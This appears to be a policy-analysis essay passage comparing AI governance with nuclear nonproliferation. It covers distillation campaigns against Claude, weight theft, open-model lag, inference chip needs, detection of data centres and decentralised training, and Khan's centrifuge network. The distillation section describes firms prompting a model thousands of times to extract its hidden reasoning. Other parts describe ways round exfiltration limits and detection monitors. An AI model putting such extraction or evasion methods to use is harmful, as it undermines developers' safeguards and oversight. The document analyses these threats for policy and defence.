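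| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Most of these companies wanted Claude's *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes out before it answers, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone. Anthropic normally hides or summarises this text, so the distillers tried thousands of prompts to extract it. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and kept at least some for training. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought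 transcripts from data vendors. A buyer of transcripts never has to contact the model, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes such purchases as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

These totals overstate the number of new training examples, because some of the exchanges were customer requests and Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The totals also change as investigators link more accounts to a company. In June, Anthropic had told American senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

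Even 151 million exchanges contain much less text than is used for pretraining. At 2,000 tokens each, which may be low for long programming tasks, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Training a model of V3's design on them would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or 19 days on 100 H100 chips. Distillation therefore replaces part of the later training, and the distiller still needs a capable pretrained model, which a large developer can train and a small group can download.

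Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This is largely true of companies that pretrain their own models and then put them through long rounds of trial-and-error training, but much less true of someone who starts from open weights. In March 2023, for example, a Stanford team spent under $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into a passable chatbot with 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

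How much distillation contributes is in dispute. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

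Some of the advisory's evidence conflicts with its own dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of V3 and R1 had come out, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the originals, but the advisory does not estimate how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise criticizes the disclosures in general for counting exchanges without measuring how much China's AI industry gained from them.

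The accusers also have their own interests. According to a memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, Anthropic presented a commercial dispute as a national security matter and used it to justify controls on chip sales to China. Fortune (2026) reported disagreement about where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. American law does little to settle this because export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI companies.

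Distillation has no equivalent in nuclear fuel, because a customer who buys electricity from a reactor can't recover enriched uranium from it. An AI company can reduce distillation by choosing its customers more carefully. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. It also says that Z.ai gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, a publicly available model with stronger safeguards. But the American agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

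A distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation helped a student model acquire dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject, apparently because general reasoning carries over. Filtering out dangerous questions would therefore not be enough to stop these abilities from spreading.

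### Stolen weights

A thief who got the weights would have the whole model at once, without having to ask it millions of questions. The standard study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It identifies 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. It also defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that reaching the highest level would take years of work and help from governments. In the meantime, they recommend steps such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for dishonest insiders.

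Two confirmed leaks of trained models involved systems that were not among the most capable of their time. NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, confirmed a break-in in October 2022, after which its image model circulated online. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older language model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for China's benefit, but he took documents rather than model weights.

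No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is weaker evidence that no theft has occurred than it would be for uranium, because a company whose weights are copied may never notice, or may prefer not to announce it.

Model weights are large files, so defenders can look for theft by measuring how much data leaves. In 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out, which gives security staff time to notice. This is more like a radiation detector at a factory gate than an inventory, because it checks what is leaving. It works best where little other data needs to leave. A busy AI service sends out terabytes of legitimate text, which could hide a slow theft.

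Stealing a model also has limited benefit if similar models will soon be free to download. The thief gains only the time until open-weight developers catch up, although the gain could be much larger if the developer has never released the stolen model.

### How far behind are open models?

Analysts usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Open models were once far behind. In 2023, Llama 2 got 40 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek-V3 almost equalled GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the gap narrowed again in 2025 and then seems to have settled. FutureSearch also found that no open model had ever led the broad rankings outright.

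Most recent estimates fall between three and eight months. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's general index, its *Open-weight models*, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
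| UK institute, reported by Semafor, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Checking furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by FutureSearch, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests | 8 months |

The longer lag estimates may be more accurate for dangerous abilities. FutureSearch suggests that the gap is wider on tests whose questions are less public, which would make sense if developers tune their models to the well-known tests. The hacking estimates also measure an ability that governments particularly want to control.

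Converting scores into months adds uncertainty. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. The method also measures only how long open models took to match earlier closed models. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model by then scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models would take to reach that score. Any lag counted from release dates also leaves out models that companies use only internally.

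Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. That reassures a company selling the best model, but a government worried about one particular ability can expect open models that are free to download to have that ability about half a year after it first goes on sale.

### One copy and a large fleet

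The strongest counterargument is that running models on a large scale takes many chips. The number depends on how many copies someone wants to run.

Memory determines how many chips are needed to run one copy of a model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs 13 chips. These chips usually come in machines of eight, so in practice the user would need 16, which leaves some memory for the text the model is working on. Renting 16 chips would cost $32 to $48 an hour at $2 to $3 per chip, a typical hourly price in 2025. Kimi K3 would need about 40 chips at one byte per weight, and roughly half as many if the user compressed the weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality.

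A fleet needs far fewer chips per agent than a single agent running alone, because one loaded copy of the model can answer many requests at once. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 its service generated 168 billion tokens using about 1,800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, and that each user received about 21 tokens a second. That implies about 93,000 streams of text at any moment, or roughly 50 per chip.

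Agents that work for hours on a task keep much more text in memory than those users did, so fewer fit on each chip. The last column assumes five:

| Agents working at once | Chips at 50 agents per chip | Chips at 5 agents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Restricting chips can still limit very large fleets of AI agents. A government that wanted a million agents for research or cyberattacks would need about as many chips as a leading developer uses for training, and restricting its supply would hold it back for years after it had the weights. But a criminal group could run one copy on two rented machines, and a thousand agents on too few chips for outsiders to notice. Fleets are also easier to spread over many buildings than most training runs, because separate copies don't need to exchange data constantly,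 though spreading them out loses some efficiency.

### How much time control over training buys

Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may delay people's access to an AI capability rather than prevent it, and that society should use the delay to prepare. The evidence suggests a delay of roughly four to eight months if leading developers keep their weights secret but others remain free to train, distil and publish models.

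Restricting other developers' chips should delay them longer. At the eight-month halving rate for training compute, a developer limited to a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about 27 months, and one limited to a hundredth in about 53. Actual followers have caught up faster. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out, compared with the 28 months implied by the halving rate. Distillation may explain some of the difference, and an error in the GPT-5 estimate could explain some too. In either case, the longer delays are plausible only if developers also protect their weights and limit copying through their services, and if nobody publishes an equivalent model.

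Oversight of inference could extend control past the end of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the available methods by readiness. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, and regulators could use those records now. Identity checks on large customers would need some more work, mainly because a customer rejected by one provider can split the job among several others. Software that classifies workloads from power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Billing records and identity checks would work as well for a fleet of agents as for a training run, but none of the three methods covers chips that the user owns.

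A company that runs its own model can see much more of how it is used. Anthropic discovered a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and banned its accounts. It found the group because the requests passed through its servers. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research, was building software to plan attacks on air defences. The user had connected that software to a second model running on an internal network. Anthropic could cut off the user's access to Claude but not to the second model.

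Inference oversight is most useful against large operations on rented chips. It can't reach someone running a downloaded model on sixteen chips of their own, so the defences against that person have to be elsewhere, for example at the firms that sell synthetic DNA or in the software that a hacker would attack. The time available to strengthen those defences is the months before a model with the relevant ability becomes free to download.

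## Whether AI training is becoming harder to detect

Someone with a downloaded model can run it on two machines, but developers of the most advanced models use sites that draw as much electricity as a large city. These sites are growing, although people who cite the centrifuge as a precedent expect them to shrink. Meanwhile, the site needed to train a model of any fixed ability is getting smaller.

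### The largest sites

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of *IT power* (the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling). By November Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so New Carlisle at full power gives off about four times as much heat as the ten-bomb plutonium reactor in the National Academies' example.

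The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In August 2024 the leading site, owned by Google, had computing capacity equivalent to 80,000 H100 chips. By May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had the equivalent of 760,000, Epoch AI estimates. Builders can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

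A large data centre is not proof of a large training run, because its operator may divide the chips among several customers or use them to run finished models. These figures also give capacity, not actual consumption.

### What observers can measure

Outsiders learn about these sites mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Satellite images taken over time show when workers clear the land, finish the roofs and install the equipment.

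The cooling equipment is especially informative because it limits how much heat the site can get rid of, and therefore how much power the chips can use. Analysts count the units, estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, and allow for heat from other equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Images of one Google building in Omaha show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in the building's permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server. They often have to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

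Few estimates are as close as the one for Omaha. Epoch calculates that 80 percent of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so New Carlisle may not be the larger of the two. Wrong assumptions can cause bigger errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook the condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Combining sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, cooling included, and Epoch settled on 147.

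These methods also work outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Analysts had lowered these estimates from 184 megawatts and 89,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 0.9 at Colossus 2. Export controls that leave Chinese companies with less efficient chips therefore mean that the same amount of computation requires larger data centres, which are easier to see.

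Images can also show that a company's announcement was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. It removed the extra turbines after the public complained.

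### The power needed for a fixed ability

These large sites don't show how much power someone would need to repeat today's training a few years from now. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100s complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Adding 14 percent for other computing equipment, as Epoch does, brings the total for 100,000 chips to about 145 megawatts.

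Two kinds of progress reduce this figure. Newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity. Record computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and record power about 2.3-fold, so operations per unit of energy have been rising about 1.4-fold a year. Better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, by about 2.8-fold a year if the requirement halves every eight months. The two gains multiply:

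1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 4

The power needed for a month-long run to reach the same ability therefore falls about fourfold a year, or about 256-fold over four years. The slow estimate in the table assumes that the compute requirement halves every 14 months and that energy efficiency improves 1.25-fold a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's older data for 2019 to 2025. The fast estimate assumes that the compute requirement halves every five months and that efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year.

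| Years later | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 MW | 145 MW | 145 MW |
| 1 | 64 MW | 36 MW | 20 MW |
| 2 | 28 MW | 9 MW | 2.7 MW |
| 3 | 13 MW | 2.3 MW | 360 kW |
| 4 | 5.5 MW | 570 kW | 50 kW |

The range is very wide, mostly because of uncertainty about training methods. But even in the slow case, a run that needed one of the world's largest data centres in 2024 would fit in an ordinary commercial one four years later.

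Switching from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity needed for each separative work unit about fifty-fold. The electricity needed to train an AI to a fixed level of ability falls by the same factor in under three years in the middle estimate, and in almost five in the slow estimate. After four years, the middle estimate is 570 kilowatts, two or three times the figure Habib and the National Academies give for a small centrifuge plant.

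However, the centrifuge's saving came from a machine that already worked, while the AI figure depends on two trends continuing, and either could slow. The AI saving also helps only developers who accept an older level of ability, because the power needed to stay at the frontier grows 2.3-fold a year. The power needed for a fixed ability falls fourfold a year, so the ratio between the two grows about ninefold a year.

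A serious training run can already be physically small. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that started at Stanford, began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest training run conducted in public and gives 1 December as the expected finish date for the main run. The run uses eleven racks of 72 Nvidia chips each, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), a Chinese news report. It is planned to use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three months. A rack of this type draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, so the run needs about 1.4 megawatts, less than a seven-hundredth of New Carlisle's capacity.

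Marin also shows that developers do not automatically get the full benefit of better hardware. By these figures, it performs about as many operations per kilowatt-hour as DeepSeek-V3's training did in 2024, although its chips are a generation newer and rated as considerably more efficient. The chips appear to run at under a fifth of their full speed, which may be because the team had to write some of its own software for spreading this kind of model across them. The middle estimate probably describes the most skilled developers better than newcomers.

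### Training spread over many sites

Developers could also change the signature of training by dividing a run among many sites. In the usual method, called data parallelism, every group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the groups exchange the adjustments they have calculated and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. This exchange takes moments inside a data centre but would be far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

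In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind avoided much of this problem with a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their accumulated changes. This cuts communication 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch calculates from figures in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run on one. Nobody has tried training across anywhere near that many sites.

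Several groups have since used such methods to train language models over the internet. The table lists three runs, with training compute calculated as six FLOP per weight per token. The last column compares them with xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Run | Weights | Participants | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 at once | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.01% |
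| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 in total | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.005% |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on as many as 112 H100s. The participants trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for about 8 minutes, so the chips were working 82 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-2, the company took an existing model with 32 billion weights and improved its reasoning by trial and error. This kind of training is easier to spread out, because most of the computation goes into generating attempted answers, which separate machines can do independently. More than 800 machines contributed. But Prime Intellect trained a larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

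Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants joined over the course of the run, and about 17 contributed at any moment. Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only the most important changes, in a compressed form less than a hundredth of the full size. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips worked 94.5 percent of the time.

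Lidin and colleagues attribute this to connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The numbers seem to fit only if those limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips. With the compression they describe, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The sites probably needed several gigabits a second, a speed available to many businesses but few homes.

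The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1 on a common test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, but did worse on some tests of common sense. This is a good result for the training method, but it counts against the idea that small developers can match older models with far less compute. Llama 2 came out 32 months earlier and took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than twice as much as Covenant-72B. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a sixteenth of Llama 2's compute would have been enough to match it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Covenant's developers were testing a way to train over the internet, not trying to save compute.

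Pluralis-8B used much more modest hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing the model among the participants so that no single machine had to hold all of it. Most of the 330 contributors used consumer graphics cards, and they joined and left throughout the 40-day run. The system processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have. The model is tiny by current standards, and its training used only a thirtieth as much text as DeepSeek used for V3.

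Large companies are working on the same problem for other reasons. Google wants to use spare chips in different places and keep training when some fail. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the accompanying paper, finds that quality was comparable across several model sizes and designs, and that the method did not harm later refinement.

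*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for regulation, distinguishes companies linking their own big data centres from communities pooling small machines over the internet. The two affect detection very differently. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still need more than 800 megawatts, about as much as Stargate Abilene has now, so observers would have twelve large sites to find instead of one. Epoch also expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to splitting runs this way.

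Pooling small machines over the internet would remove the large signature, but training runs done this way use far less compute than frontier runs. Epoch found in December 2025 that their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates, they would take about five and a half years to catch up. The obstacle is finding enough willing participants. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have done a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network as costly as Bitcoin's could manage about 3 × 10²⁷, but Bitcoin pays its participants. Epoch doubts that internet training will reach the frontier this decade.

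A volunteer network the size of Folding@home would exceed the European Union's training compute threshold and match the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch concludes that such networks limit which models governments can regulate through large data centres. So far, these projects have been easy to notice because they recruit strangers in public, and Covenant's developers coordinated theirs through a public blockchain.

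### New kinds of hardware

Some engineers hope to replace today's AI chips with hardware that uses far less energy. Photonic processors represent numbers as light and multiply them by passing the light through adjustable components. Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and do the multiplication there, so they use less energy moving data. Neuromorphic chips consist of artificial neurons that use energy mainly when they fire. Any of these could in principle do the same work as today's chips with a small fraction of the power, as the centrifuge did for earlier uranium enrichment technology.

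Most published demonstrations of photonic, analog and neuromorphic chips up to the start of 2026 ran models already trained on ordinary chips. The American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its photonic processor could run the language model BERT and play Atari games. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with about 1.4 trillion per watt for an H100 at similar precision. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on analog chips, which used much less energy per operation than an H100, though at lower precision. A language model with 370 million weights has run on Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chip. SpikingBrain, a much larger Chinese model from 2025 that borrows ideas from neuromorphic computing, was trained on conventional graphics chips.

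Researchers have so far trained only small networks on the new hardware. In 2023, a Stanford group trained tiny networks on a photonic chip to sort points on a plane into two groups. That year, researchers at Tsinghua University taught an analog chip simple image and speech recognition tasks. Another Tsinghua group trained optical networks with millions of weights in 2024, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3.

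Training is harder than running a model because the machine has to change the weights as well as use them. A run like DeepSeek-V3's adjusts the weights about 235,000 times, often by very small amounts. Analog components are noisy, and memory cells do not always change by the intended amount, so small adjustments can get lost. Converting signals between light or analog currents and digital memory also uses energy, which can offset much of the energy saving.

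A new machine would count as AI's centrifuge only if it could train a general language model from scratch to the same quality as ordinary chips do. It would also have to save a large amount of energy across the whole system, including conversion, memory and cooling. If ordinary chips keep becoming 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, they will need more than eleven years to match a machine that is fifty times as efficient as they are today. Factories would also have to be able to make the machine in quantity. None of the demonstrations described here comes close to meeting these conditions. The technology could still succeed, as centrifuges did after early failures, but laser enrichment shows that an efficient laboratory process may not become a working plant soon.

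Better methods and ordinary chips are already making AI training harder to detect. They produce most of the effect that people expect from a new kind of machine, but without any single event that would alert a regulator.

### Would anyone notice an undeclared data centre?

Published sources disagree about how easily data centres can be detected. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes large central data centres as easily detectable. The Federation of American Scientists' study finds satellite images useful for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". It also reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that such images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside.

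These views mostly concern different tasks. Following a known site is fairly easy, while finding an unknown one usually starts with a tip. Epoch discovers sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and then examines the images. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi. After reading that some of the buildings were in Madison County, it searched the county for ones that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find one site by accident while examining another. As far as is publicly known, untargeted satellite searches did not find any of the hidden enrichment plants either.

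Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, concentrates on the United States, and has far less money than an intelligence agency. Even with good images and helpful permit offices, a public effort like this still has many sites to add, most of which nobody is trying to hide. Many are probably below 100 megawatts, where Epoch says data centres become harder to find.

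Heat and electricity use could provide other leads. Ansari considers both ready for coarse detection, and mentions infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared data centres. The Ajman site, with 100 megawatts on 100,000 square metres, would average 1,000 watts per square metre, about six times the figure for a typical centrifuge plant but a tenth of the figure for a diffusion plant. Ansari adds that inspectors cannot tell AI training from weather simulation or other heavy computing by power use alone, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

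That missing figure matters because false alarms could far outnumber real discoveries. Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial sites that use about as much power as a mid-sized data centre, and one of them is an undeclared data centre. If a monitoring method wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, inspectors would get about 50 false alarms for one real discovery. They would need another source of information or the right to visit many of the sites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes combining electricity data with chip exports and cloud records, and sending inspectors when something looks unusual.

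Nobody has tested detection on a real violation, because no international rule yet requires states to declare their data centres. Larger sites are probably much easier to detect. A gigawatt site needs as much power as a city and many months of construction on open land, so a major intelligence service would very likely notice one, though it might not learn which models its owner was training there. At 50 to 100 megawatts, detection probably depends on whether someone has a reason to look in the right area.

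No one has shown how to recognise a training run of one or two megawatts from outside. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average during training, based on the daily consumption that Ansari cites. That is less than Habib's small centrifuge plant draws. In the middle estimate, the power needed for a month-long run that took 145 megawatts in 2024 falls below 50 megawatts within a year and below 2 megawatts a little over three years after the original run started. From then on, a government has to detect these runs from other evidence, such as who bought the chips.

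## Tracking components: centrifuge parts and AI chips

When a site is too small to recognise from outside, investigators can look at what its owner bought. Intelligence services have followed orders for centrifuge parts since the 1970s, and American prosecutors now follow shipments of AI chips. The best-documented nuclear case is A. Q. Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology to at least three governments. Experts still disagree about whether the network helped or hindered its customers.

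### What Khan sold

In the late 1970s Khan bought parts in Europe for Pakistan's programme. From 1987 his network sold that programme's two types of centrifuge abroad. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, and the later P-2 has a steel one that spins faster.

| Buyer | What it received | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 drawings and sample parts in 1987; parts for about 500 P-1s and drawings of the P-2 in the mid-1990s | Ran its first full cascade in 2006 |
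| Libya | 20 complete P-1s and parts for 200 more; two P-2s and some of the parts for 10,000 more; drawings of a bomb | Never had a working plant |
| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges of both types, with coaching | Showed visitors a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 |

The IAEA worked out most of the Iranian and Libyan entries after both governments admitted buying. The North Korean entry comes from the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time, and is less certain. Libya placed the most ambitious order, for 10,000 P-2s, which by Habib's figures could make enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year.

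The customers' machines used the same parts, so an investigator who knew what one buyer had ordered could recognise another's orders. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of North Korea, which ordered aluminium tubes in dimensions that matched the P-2. Samples that North Korea later gave the American government carried traces of highly enriched uranium. But investigators can also misread an order. Before the 2003 war, American officials argued that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for centrifuges, but they were for rockets.

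American and British intelligence services knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. According to Montgomery, they had infiltrated his network so thoroughly that they could track one consignment of centrifuge parts from the factory in Malaysia. The parts went to Dubai and then onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In October 2003 the ship's owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts but missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004.

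Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programme, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. The seizure probably hurried Libya's decision, but it can't have been the only cause, because Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. The two governments learned of the shipment from sources they already had inside the network, not from a customs inspection, and they chose when to act.

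### Did the network help its customers?

Kemp and Montgomery draw different lessons from the spread of centrifuges. Kemp examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that even developing countries may now be able to make nuclear weapons despite export controls. Kemp therefore argues that governments that want to stop proliferation should address why states want the bomb.

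The centrifuge in this argument is a Soviet design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. It had one short rotor and was *subcritical*, meaning it ran below the speed at which the rotor starts to bend and shake. Few workshops could have made it then, but ordinary industry now can. A state that wants only this basic machine may therefore not need to order anything on an export control list.

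Khan's designs were harder. The P-1 joins four rotor tubes with flexible bellows. The longer rotor separates more uranium, but it has to pass through several speeds at which it can shake itself apart. Montgomery adds that Urenco had abandoned this design before Khan stole it, and that the stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical understanding that people gain by doing and rarely write down. The plans gave a material or a dimension without the reason for choosing it, so engineers who had to change something couldn't tell what problems the change would cause.

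Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed subcritical machines themselves took two on average. Montgomery uses this estimate to argue that the stolen plans slowed Pakistan down, because it had earlier been working on its own, simpler centrifuge. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems with less industry to solve them. Montgomery quotes Khan's admission that both countries were short of facilities, skilled staff and expertise. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed but could not test a new design until 2009.

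When the network collapsed, the trail of parts exposed its customers' plans as well as Pakistan's. Knowledge of the machines also helped the makers of Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation.

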